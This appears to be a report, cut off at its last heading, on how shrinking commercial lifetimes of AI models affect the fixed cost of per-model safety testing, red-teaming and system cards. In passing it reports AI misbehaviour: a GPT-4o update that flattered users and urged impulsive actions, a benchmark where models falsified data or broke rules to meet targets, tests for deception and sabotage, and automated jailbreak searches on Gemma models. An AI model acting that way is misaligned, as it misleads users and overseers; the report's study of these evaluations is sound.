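# The fixed cost of safety work for each AI model as models earn for fewer months

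## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do safety work before they put a new model on sale. They test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, train it to refuse such requests, and publish a report on the results. Much of this work is specific to that model, so the company has to repeat it for the next one.

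The next one usually comes soon. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed the weekly sales of individual models on a large online marketplace and found that a leading model loses most of its share of revenue within months, chiefly to newer models from rival firms. That raises a worry about safety work: its cost may stay the same while the period that has to pay for it contracts. In steps, the argument runs like this:

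1. Each new model needs its own safety work. (A matter of fact, which holds with some exceptions.)
2. Most of the cost of that work does not depend on how long the model sells. (A matter of fact, though outsiders see little of the accounts.)
3. Models earn most of their revenue over a shorter and shorter period. (A matter of fact, and measurable.)
4. Safety work therefore takes a larger share of what each model earns. (Arithmetic, if monthly revenue holds steady.)
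5. Developers will therefore come under pressure to do less of it. (A prediction about behaviour.)

The condition about monthly revenue matters because a model in a fast-growing market may earn more per month and so make up for the months it loses. On the marketplace that Zhang and his co-authors studied, a model could lose nearly all of its share in a year while its revenue in dollars fell far less. A short lifetime makes safety work expensive relative to sales, but the burden grows only if lifetimes keep falling. A company under pressure to do less safety work can cut it, but it can also find a cheaper way to do it, release fewer models, or accept a smaller profit.

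### How a model is made, released and replaced

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first gather and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the main training run, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes a great deal of computing power. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it with selected examples and rewards for good answers. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then build it into a product with a chat window, tools and filters, release it, monitor how people use it and issue updates.

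After training and before release, the developer stops changing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) calls this step the freeze. Testers then examine the same model that customers will use. Conversations with customers do not change the weights, so a test result stays valid until the developer releases a retrained version.

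A frozen model answers questions as it did on the day of its release, and it loses customers only because something better comes along. In this report, a model's "commercial lifetime" is the months in which it earns most of its revenue, before a rival or successor displaces it. We don't count the time until the developer switches the model off, because developers often keep old models on sale long after most of their revenue has gone. A "model generation" is a newly trained or substantially retrained model that a developer releases as a product, as distinct from a minor update to an existing one.

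Four terms cover most of the safety work. A safety evaluation is a structured test of what dangerous things a model can do or how it tends to behave. Red-teaming is an attempt, by people or programs, to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the fault. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt its attacks to the model. Safety post-training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

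### Why test results do not carry over

Retraining can change both what a model can do and how it behaves, so last year's safety results do not automatically hold for this year's model. If they did, developers would have little safety work to pay for twice.

The change in ability is easier to see, since developers normally build a new model to get greater ability. If a test found the old model useless to a would-be bomb-maker, a developer can infer little from that result about a more capable successor.

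Changes in behaviour are harder to foresee. The same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, and, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nothing separates the two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more eager to please. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days. Although the update was a much smaller change than a new generation of model, it still shifted behaviour in a way that OpenAI had not intended.

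Laboratory work also supports this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers further trained a safety-trained model on harmless, general-purpose data and found that this partly removed its guardrails. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) surveys similar findings and adds that the choice of harmless examples matters. The researchers did not repeat the safety training afterwards, though a developer normally would. The results are therefore a good reason to redo safety post-training after a model changes, but weaker evidence that the finished successor will be unsafe.

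Comparisons between finished products give more direct evidence on that. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested models in simulated workplaces where an honest result would miss a performance target, and counted how often the models falsified data or broke the rules to hit it. They gave the same scenarios to older and newer models from the same product families. Misconduct was less common in the newer models in some families and more common in others. Most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the increases in xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT families were large enough to distinguish.

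Red-teaming results seem especially hard to reuse from one model to the next. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports an automated search for successful attacks on four successive generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks that worked on one generation rarely worked on another, and the third generation was easier to break than the second. The ranking of the generations is tentative because each search was run only a few times. The low rate of transfer helps defenders in one respect, since old attacks mostly stop working, but a developer who only replays those attacks will miss most of the new model's weak points.

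All this supports the claim that each model needs its own safety work, but company policies make exceptions. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's policy covered every frontier model (one near the limit of current ability) that the company planned to release. Google DeepMind promised a risk assessment for the first release of a new frontier model, and for later versions only if they brought meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance. Anthropic began with a quick preliminary check and required a comprehensive assessment only if the model was notably more capable than the last one to receive it. Companies revise these policies often, and METR compared versions from 2025. Still, they suggest that the argument applies fully to a model that is significantly more capable than earlier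 ones, and much less to a minor revision.

### Three kinds of cost

Whether a shorter lifetime makes safety work more burdensome depends on what kind of cost the work creates.

In this report, a "fixed cost per generation" is a cost that a developer pays for each new model and that does not depend on how long the model sells or how many customers it has. One example is the cost of having specialists test whether a new model will help with biological weapons.

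Other costs are shared across models. A developer can use the same test platform, meaning the software and secure machines on which it runs its tests, for one model after another. The benchmark by Li and colleagues is a small public example. They wrote the scenarios and scoring rules once and then applied them to many models. Sharing lowers the fixed cost per generation but doesn't remove it, because each new model still needs its own run, and someone has to pay for the computing and read the results.

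Other costs vary with use. Many products run a filter on every query to catch harmful requests or answers. When a model's lifetime shortens and it serves fewer queries, the cost of filtering falls along with the revenue. The argument therefore does not apply to the cost of running the filter, though it does apply to the work of checking that the filter is good enough for the new model.

A few costs fit none of these descriptions because they recur on a schedule. METR notes that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to update the risk reports for their most capable models on the market at regular intervals. A model that drops out of that group early needs fewer updates, so a short lifetime reduces this cost.

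Outsiders mostly can't see how a developer divides its safety budget between these kinds. Zhang and colleagues face the same problem with development spending as a whole. No developer discloses how much of that spending pays for a single version, which loses its value quickly, and how much pays for capability that carries over to later versions and lasts much longer.

The division between fixed and running costs could also change if models kept learning from their users after release. Testing a model once would no longer be enough because the model would keep changing, so much of the fixed cost would become a running cost that lasts as long as the model is in use. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that frontier models were not yet learning this way at scale.

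### Money and calendar time

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a theoretical paper on the race to build human-level AI, says that standard models of research and development treat safety testing as "a fixed cost or temporary delay". It argues that both descriptions are inadequate because testing in such a race may decide whether the product is an asset or a catastrophe. The difference between a fixed cost and a delay still matters a good deal to the argument in this report.

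Safety work costs money for salaries, computing power and outside testers' fees. It also takes up time between the day a model is ready and the day it goes on sale. A rich company can shorten this delay by hiring more people and running tests side by side, or by starting early on a snapshot, a saved version of the model from some point in its training, but it can't eliminate the delay. An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without the model's help, and the people need time to attempt the task. When a test reveals a fault, the developer has to retrain the model and test it again.

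Delay also costs a developer money in a different way, through lost sales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. The account of the market in Zhang and colleagues' paper suggests why the loss may be permanent. Buyers choose a model by comparing it with the alternatives available at the time. The developer freezes the model's abilities before the wait begins, and rivals keep improving during it, so the model has lost part of its lead by the time it is released.

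Shortages of time and money can exist together, but they call for different remedies. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, which a larger budget would only partly fix. It also describes tests of models' hacking skills that use so much computing power that building them is becoming prohibitively expensive, a problem that more money would help with. A developer that can easily afford safety work may therefore still be under strong time pressure.

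### Squeeze or offset

There are two opposing predictions about how shorter model lifetimes will affect safety work. The first, the squeeze, is that developers will do less of it for each model, or do it more hurriedly, because its fixed cost and delay take a larger share of what the model can earn. The second, the offset, is that developers will keep up its quality because they can reuse and automate much of the work and rules may require them to do the rest.

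Economic theory supports the idea of a squeeze. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), firms tend to underinvest in safety where competition is strong, fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little and products gain value as more people use them. Its example is early commercial airlines, some of which skimped on safety procedures to keep fares low. The report also acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking, and that concern for their reputation might lead companies to invest more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites formal models in which the value of being first weakens the incentive to be safe. But such a race would create pressure even if commercial lifetimes never changed, so evidence that developers are hurrying their tests does not yet show that shorter lifetimes are the reason.

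Safety work can also increase revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to other businesses, which bear losses when the model misbehaves. Those businesses will pay more for a safer model, which gives the seller an incentive to invest in safety. Competition among the buyers generally strengthens that incentive.

A developer may also wait longer between releases. Zhang and colleagues include a fixed cost for each release in their theory of the market, and they count evaluation and safety work as part of it. A small improvement does not earn back that cost, so the firm waits until it has a larger improvement to sell, and it waits longer when the fixed cost is higher. On this account, expensive safety work would lead to fewer models, each with its full set of tests.

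The case for the offset depends largely on the reuse share, which is the fraction of one model's safety work that a developer can carry over to the next, and on how much of the rest machines can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with contributors from companies, governments and universities, notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. It adds that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of oversight. In that case, part of the saving would come from knowing less about whether the model is safe.

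## How long a model earns, and how much

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The model held first place in a ranking of model ability for 61 days, and together with its update, GPT-5.1, it was OpenAI's main model for about four months. OpenAI will stop selling access to GPT-5 in December 2026, sixteen months after release. Each of these periods is a rough guide to GPT-5's commercial lifetime, but none measures it directly.

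### Four ways to measure a lifetime

The simplest measure of how long a model earns is the time from its release until its developer replaces it with a newer flagship. This works well for a consumer product such as ChatGPT, where the developer moves most users to the new model at once. Businesses that buy access through an API, which lets their own software call a model, choose which model to use, and they don't always choose the strongest. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) cites spending data from the finance company Ramp showing that Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 11 percent of spending on Anthropic's models a month after its June 2026 release.

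Rankings of ability give a shorter figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index and counts the days until a newer model beats the leader. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The seventeen models that took the lead after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and acknowledges that a stricter rule would lengthen several leads. GPT-5's lead ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, a premium version of the same model that scored half a point higher.

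A model can also keep its customers after losing first place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from the top of Epoch AI's index in September 2024. Early in 2025, after an update, it earned more than 80 percent of revenue on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied. It lost three quarters of that share in the four weeks after its successor was released by Anthropic.

Official retirement dates err in the other direction. OpenAI labels a model "deprecated" when it announces the model's retirement, but customers can keep using it until the shutdown date. GPT-5's shutdown date is 11 December 2026, and OpenAI gave six months' notice, according to the technical website Private DevOps. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of retirement dates, gives 22 January 2027 for Claude Opus 4.5, fourteen months after its release, although a newer Opus model followed it after only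 73 days. Anthropic already lists Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, as a legacy model but will not retire it before April 2027.

Zhang and colleagues collected such dates for 141 model versions from four developers. The median version stayed available for 16 months, ranging from 10 months at Google to 18 at OpenAI. Developers typically announced the retirement after 11 months, by which time the model had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. A distributor may drop a model sooner. In July 2026, GitHub announced that it would withdraw Claude Sonnet 4.6 from its coding assistant, Copilot, for all customers except individual subscribers on annual plans. The model was less than six months old, and Anthropic had said it would not retire the model before February 2027.

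The fourth measure, the decline in a model's sales, best approximates its commercial lifetime, but the public data cover only part of the market.

### How fast sales fall away

Zhang and colleagues tracked each model's share of weekly revenue on OpenRouter from its fourth week on sale, to give customers time to adopt it. The median frontier model lost half of its share in the next twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty weeks. After a year, it had about 4 percent of its initial share left.

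How quickly a model lost share depended heavily on what customers used it for. In programming, which makes up half of the traffic, a frontier model's share halved in nine weeks. In role-play, this took about seven months. In translation, its share did not decline over the first year, partly because customers were still adopting the model for much of that time. A developer that sells mainly to programmers therefore has less than the average time to earn back its costs.

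The paper explains the decline with a formula. A model's share shrinks each year at the rate

θ × (1 − s) × g

where θ measures how strongly buyers favour more capable models, s is the model's own market share, and g is the yearly growth in the capability of its rivals. The paper puts θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, which means that a model one standard deviation better than another sells about fifteen times as much at the same price. Rivals improve by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a typical frontier model's own share is under 2 percent. Multiplying these gives a rate of about 2.8 a year, which would leave a model with 6 percent of its initial share after twelve months. When the researchers instead added up the share that other models actually took, the result was equivalent to about 8 percent remaining. The two methods use different inputs, so their agreement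 is decent evidence that improvement by rivals drives the decline.

OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, by changing one line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly absent from the data, and they probably switch more slowly because they have to test a new model in their own systems first. The data also omit the developers' own consumer products, where the decline is probably at least as fast. The twelve-week figure is best read as the rate for customers who can easily change supplier.

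Newer models from other firms took about four fifths of the share that a frontier model lost. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely the researchers assumed a firm's models substitute for one another. When a customer moves to the same developer's next model, the developer keeps the revenue, but only after doing a second round of safety work.

Market growth offset much of the lost share. Over a typical frontier model's first year, paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold, so a model that kept a twelfth of its share earned as much as before. The median frontier model still on sale after a year had lost only 8 percent of its revenue in dollars. That figure understates the loss, because OpenRouter grew faster than the developers did and because the weakest models were no longer on sale. Using the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total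 revenue instead gives a drop of 67 to 78 percent.

Zhang and colleagues used the same data to estimate a model's lifetime revenue. They divided the large developers' reported revenue among their models according to each model's share on OpenRouter. The median model's lifetime revenue equaled about five months of revenue at its early rate.

### Whether lifetimes are getting shorter

The interval between releases across the whole industry is a poor guide to how long each model earns. Tunguz counted about 20 new models a month from the major developers, or two every three days, but a model clearly takes longer than a day and a half to become obsolete. Suppose ten firms each replace their flagship every six months. A new flagship then appears every 18 days, though each one serves for six months. If ten more firms join at the same pace, the interval halves but the service life stays the same.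 Zhang and colleagues' formula includes the speed at which rivals improve, but not the number of launches.

Intervals between one firm's releases can mislead in the same way. The reference site endoflife.date lists eight OpenAI releases between 29 September and 19 November 2026. They include two image generators and a cybersecurity model, which do not replace the company's general-purpose models.

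Comparing successive models in one product line makes more sense. By Epoch AI's release dates, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 lasted 111 days before its successor arrived, Opus 4.5 lasted 73, Opus 4.6 lasted 70 and Opus 4.7 lasted 42. This is a clear decline, though the series is short. OpenAI's dates show no such pattern. GPT-5 lasted 98 days before GPT-5.1 appeared, GPT-5.1 lasted 28, GPT-5.2 lasted 84 and GPT-5.4 lasted 49. In autumn 2026, the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol was again 49 days, according to endoflife.date.

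Epoch AI's ranking also fits a pattern of shorter leads, but most of the change came early. GPT-4 faced few serious rivals in 2023, and no later model has come near its 352 days in the lead. The next three longest leads, of 84 to 98 days, all began in 2024. The longest since then is GPT-5's, at 61 days.

Other evidence points the other way. Tunguz looked at the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and found that gains of three points or more in the top score came about 3.5 months apart. The many releases in between made small improvements or none, and the number of releases per month had not risen since November 2025. He also found that about 84 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter went to models that scored more than 10 percent below the best one available, usually because they were far cheaper. These customers have little reason to switch each time a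 new model takes the lead. His figures exclude usage bought directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where customers probably use the best models more.

Zhang and colleagues' results also hint that models are losing market share more slowly. Their estimate of θ, the strength of buyers' preference for capability, fell by about a fifth, from 3.19 up to May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. If rivals had kept improving at the same pace, a model's share would have shrunk about a fifth more slowly in the later period. Their twelve-week figure is an average over models that entered the market between March 2024 and April 2026, so it cannot show a trend.

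Model lifetimes are short, and much shorter than when GPT-4 was current. There is good evidence that they are still getting shorter for Anthropic's Opus line, but only weak evidence for other models.

### What GPT-5 earned

Developers do not publish revenue by model. For GPT-5, the nearest substitute is an estimate by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, which Epoch AI published in January and revised in March. They treated everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, including older models and ChatGPT subscriptions, as a single bundle. Their 127-day period includes GPT-5.1 and ends with the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, because GPT-5.2 appeared to have a newly trained base model.

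OpenAI's revenue first passed $1 billion a month in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. Sevilla and colleagues assumed steady growth between those points, which gives an average of about $1.5 billion a month and about $6 billion in total for the bundle.

The researchers also estimated that running the models cost about $4 billion in computing power, including for free users. Reports of OpenAI's profit margin implied that it spent about $8.8 billion on running its models in 2025, and the researchers assumed that GPT-5's months accounted for the same share of that cost as of the year's revenue. Subtracting the $4 billion from revenue in those months leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, nearly all of which went to staff, marketing and administration.

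By the same estimate, OpenAI spent roughly $15 billion on research and development in 2025, about $5 billion of it in the four months between the release of its earlier model o3 in April and that of GPT-5 in August. The $2 billion that GPT-5 earned was less than half of that $5 billion. At the same rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have had to remain the flagship for more than ten months to cover the full amount. Safety testing and safety training are part of a model's development, but the estimate does not include a separate figure for them.

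Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the starting date is a convenient choice. Counting the work on earlier reasoning models that helped to build GPT-5 would raise its estimated cost, while excluding the part of the four months' spending that will benefit later models would lower it. Moderate changes to the assumptions would still not close the gap.

They also extended the calculation to GPT-5.2. OpenAI made about another $2 billion in gross profit during GPT-5.2's three months as the default model, which brought the total for all three models to about $4 billion. They estimated the three models' combined development cost at over $7 billion and thought three more months of sales might cover it. GPT-5.2 did not get those three months, because GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026.

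A developer can for a while keep releasing models that never pay for themselves, because investors accept losses from a fast-growing company and each model can still attract customers who stay for the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability, which carries over from one model to the next, fades by 40 to 50 percent a year, while a single model's share of revenue falls by 96 percent a year. On that view, a company recovers its research spending over several models, but safety work that applies to only one model has to pay off within that model's much shorter life.

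### Whether revenue per generation has fallen

The documents for Anthropic's stock market listing allow a rough check on whether growth in monthly revenue has made up for shorter lifetimes.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, too early to include third-quarter results. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave the revenue figure then in circulation, $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. An amended prospectus a week later put third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, up 47 percent from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). First-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, Augment's compilation of public reports. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue was only $1.4 billion. Revenue in the second quarter of 2025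 was about $0.8 billion, based on the more than fourteenfold growth over the following year reported in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The method Sevilla and colleagues used for GPT-5 can also give a rough revenue figure for each Opus model, by counting the whole company's revenue between that model's release and the next. The table assumes smooth growth within each quarter and through the last quarter of 2025. It includes OpenAI's two flagship periods for comparison, and the GPT-5.2 figure is based on the monthly revenue that Sevilla and colleagues give.

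| Flagship | Period | Days | Company revenue in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | August to December 2025 | 127 | about $6 billion |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 to March 2026 | 84 | about $5.4 billion |
| Opus 4.1 | August to November 2025 | 111 | about $2.3 billion |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 to February 2026 | 73 | about $2.7 billion |
| Opus 4.6 | February to April 2026 | 70 | about $4.8 billion |
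| Opus 4.7 | April to May 2026 | 42 | about $5 billion |

At Anthropic, revenue per flagship roughly doubled while the time each one served fell by more than half. At OpenAI, that time fell by a third and revenue per flagship fell by about a tenth, while gross profit stayed at about $2 billion. So far, sales growth has offset most or all of the effect of the shorter periods.

These numbers overstate what each flagship earned, because both companies also sell cheaper and older models. Each new Opus also counts as a full generation here, though Anthropic may have retrained some of them much less than others. The series stops in May 2026 because Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June as a stronger model alongside Opus, which made it less clear which model was the flagship.

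Growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter, which makes the outlook less certain. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models losing ground to rivals' models, as Zhang and colleagues' account of the market would predict. Prices played a smaller part. Nolan reports that price cuts introduced with new models, together with contract discounts, reduced the quarter's revenue by about $600 million. Costs rose faster than sales, so higher revenue per model did not leave the company with more money to spare. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to buy extra computing power at high short-term prices.

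Even at the slower growth rate, a model's time as flagship would have to shrink a lot before its revenue fell. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so it would have taken in nearly $8 billion over the 42 days that Opus 4.7 served as flagship. A flagship would have had to be replaced after 27 days for that total to fall to the $5 billion Anthropic took in during Opus 4.7's period.

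## What is done again for each model, and what it costs

Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship for 70 days, from February to April 2026. Before releasing it, Anthropic ran what it called its most comprehensive safety evaluation so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is 212 pages long. About 68 pages cover the model's behavior, such as whether it deceives people or takes risky actions without asking. Another 38 cover dangerous abilities, and 30 cover ordinary skills such as programming and financial analysis. Anthropic describes the steps in order and often gives the number of people, hours or attempts involved, but it doesn't give prices.

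### How Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 did well enough on general tests to need the comprehensive assessment that Anthropic's policy reserves for notably stronger models. Staff began testing before training had finished. They examined several snapshots with safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the version Anthropic planned to release. They included the helpful-only snapshots because a model's refusal to answer a question about viruses gives little evidence of what it can do. Some snapshots were better at biology and others at hacking, so Anthropic counted the highest score that any of them reached.

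This method is cautious but multiplies the cost, since each extra snapshot needs its own run of the automated tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, gives an extreme example. The research group EleutherAI released 154 snapshots of each of 16 models, and running a standard set of tests on that many snapshots can take more computing power than the main training did.

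Three teams split the testing of dangerous abilities. The biology team ran automated tests and two uplift trials. In one trial, twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write a detailed plan for a novel piece of biological work. Those who could use the model scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet, though the expert graders did not generally judge any one plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In the other trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was an average below 1.8. More than a dozen specialists also red-teamed the model on every stage of a biological attack.

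The cyber team gave Opus 4.6 hacking puzzles, with 30 attempts at each. The AI research team tested whether the model could speed up machine-learning code or train small models. It passed most of these AI research tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that it was below the threshold, which is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff instead, which must have cost very little. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to reach the threshold within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic went back to the five who disagreed and found that they either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It does not report a similar follow-up with the other eleven, so the fact that nobody disagreed in the end is weaker evidence than it looks.

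Other staff studied the model's behaviour. They ran automated audits of thousands of conversations, reviewed training data, tested the model's capacity for sabotage and looked at how employees and some customers had used it in pilots. They also interviewed the model about its welfare.

The three teams summarised their findings in a capability report, and a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised it. Outside organisations also ran tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week for its biology tests and one week for its hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute and two private testers, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, ran tests too. Anthropic doesn't run its own tests for chemical weapons, and it relies on an agency of the US Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological risks.

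Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision to release the model under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against misuse and theft. The company could not cleanly rule out that the model had reached the AI-research threshold, so it also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage and published it on 10 February, shortly after the launch.

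### What later assessments added and dropped

System cards can get shorter from one model to the next. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 had 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The next card, from September, had just over 200, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos has fewer, and organisations have to apply for access. Anthropic can therefore use one set of ability tests for both products, but it has to check that Fable's extra safeguards work.

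Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through its system card section by section. Compared with the card for Opus 4.6, the new card adds a report by METR on the model's capabilities, a section on malicious influence campaigns, and moves hacking into its own chapter.

Anthropic no longer writes a separate sabotage report for each model. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several models at once, including unreleased ones, and the Fable 5.2 card updates the assessment of alignment risk by describing only what has changed. A cost that Anthropic paid for one model in February was therefore partly shared across models by autumn. The *Risk Report* also sets new thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. This change probably created some new work, because results measured against an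 old threshold don't establish whether a model is below the new one.

### What it costs to run an automated test

Most of the available prices are for tests of ordinary ability.

| Test | Date of price | What it covers | Total | Per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks | April 2026 | Nine models, one run each | about $40,000 | about $4,400 |
| The same, with eight repeats | April 2026 | A calculation; nobody paid this bill | about $320,000 | about $36,000 |
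| PaperBench | April 2026 | One agent, 20 research papers | about $9,500 | about $9,500 |
| MLE-Bench | April 2026 | One agent, 75 machine-learning contests | about $5,500 | about $5,500 |
| AutoformBench | November 2026 | Nine models, 341 mathematics problems, one attempt each | $125,606 | about $14,000 |

The first four rows come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, spent the $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate published machine-learning papers from scratch. About $8,000 of its price is for running the model, here OpenAI's o1, which is now two years old. Most of the rest is for a second model that grades the work.

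*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) was far more expensive per attempt, at about $41. Models had to write proofs that a computer can check, and could use up to $200 of computing on each problem. Failed attempts accounted for 62 percent of the spending, partly because a model that can't solve a problem may keep trying until its budget runs out. Safety tests could be expensive for the same reason. A developer hopes its model will fail at a dangerous task, but has to let the model try for a long time to be confident in that result.

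These prices are only a rough guide to the cost of safety tests. Many safety tests consist of short questions and are much cheaper. Tests of dangerous abilities are more like the ones in the table, but a developer runs them many times on several snapshots. It also pays its own computing costs, which are presumably lower than the list prices behind most of these figures. In its assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 puzzles in a public hacking benchmark, leaving out three partly for lack of time. With 30 attempts at each puzzle, that makes 1,110 attempts per snapshot, which would cost from about $2,000 at the leaderboard's average price to about $45,000 at AutoformBench's.

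The computing need not take long. A PaperBench attempt runs for 12 hours and an MLE-Bench attempt for 24, but a developer with enough machines can run all the attempts at once. Reading the results is slower. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, about 40 percent of attempts ran into errors in the test environment, so someone has to find out whether a failure came from the model or the test.

An automated test run is a fixed cost for each model generation. The amount depends on the number of tasks, snapshots and repeats, and on how expensive the model is to run.

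### What it costs to build one

Developers can spread the cost of building a test over many models, but building one takes a lot of skilled labour, even when another group has already designed it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes adding published tests to a free library of more than 70. Volunteers worked in five-week programmes, each with a manager and five to ten engineers. The engineers checked that their version of a test gave results within 5 percent of the original, often on only a sample of the questions because they could not afford to run them all. Whenever someone changed a test's code, a person had to repeat the manual checks, so a shared test also has running costs.

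Some tests also require buying expensive information. Chris Canal, the head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would attack serious software flaws that nobody has made public. EquiStamp would have to buy information about these flaws on the open market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the bidders include the governments of Russia and North Korea. This is Canal's estimate for a proposed test, and Axios doesn't report that EquiStamp bought any. At that price, ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of writing the test. The flaws would also become much less useful for testing once the software's makers fixed them and published the details, because later models could learn the answers in training.

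### Why the price of testing rises

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running well-known science, mathematics and programming benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because newer models were larger and did much more reasoning before they answered.

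Safety testers gain little from the falling price, since they have to test the newest model and try to draw out its full abilities. For example, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 reason at length in most of its tests of dangerous abilities. But the increase in cost may not continue at the same rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, which is less than Fable 5.1 cost.

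Tasks are also getting longer. Once a model passes the easy tests, testers need harder ones to find its limits, and these usually take more hours of work. Some of the goals Anthropic set for Opus 4.6 in AI research correspond to about 40 hours of work by a human expert. Testers often need people to attempt the tasks too, for comparison. For RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks with a limit of eight hours each, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts. That is up to 568 hours of skilled work, though METR had to pay for it only once.

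Agents are often unreliable, so testers also need to run each test several times. On a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, one agent succeeded 60 percent of the time on a single run, but succeeded on all of eight runs only 25 percent of the time. For a dangerous task, even a low success rate may matter, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds once in 30 attempts would probably look harmless if tested only once.

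Some tests need few repeats. Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times on 72 problems, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. The models could check a proof as they wrote it, which may explain the consistency. A developer could save money by repeating only the tests whose results vary, but it has to run each test several times to find out which ones do.

### Experts and uplift trials

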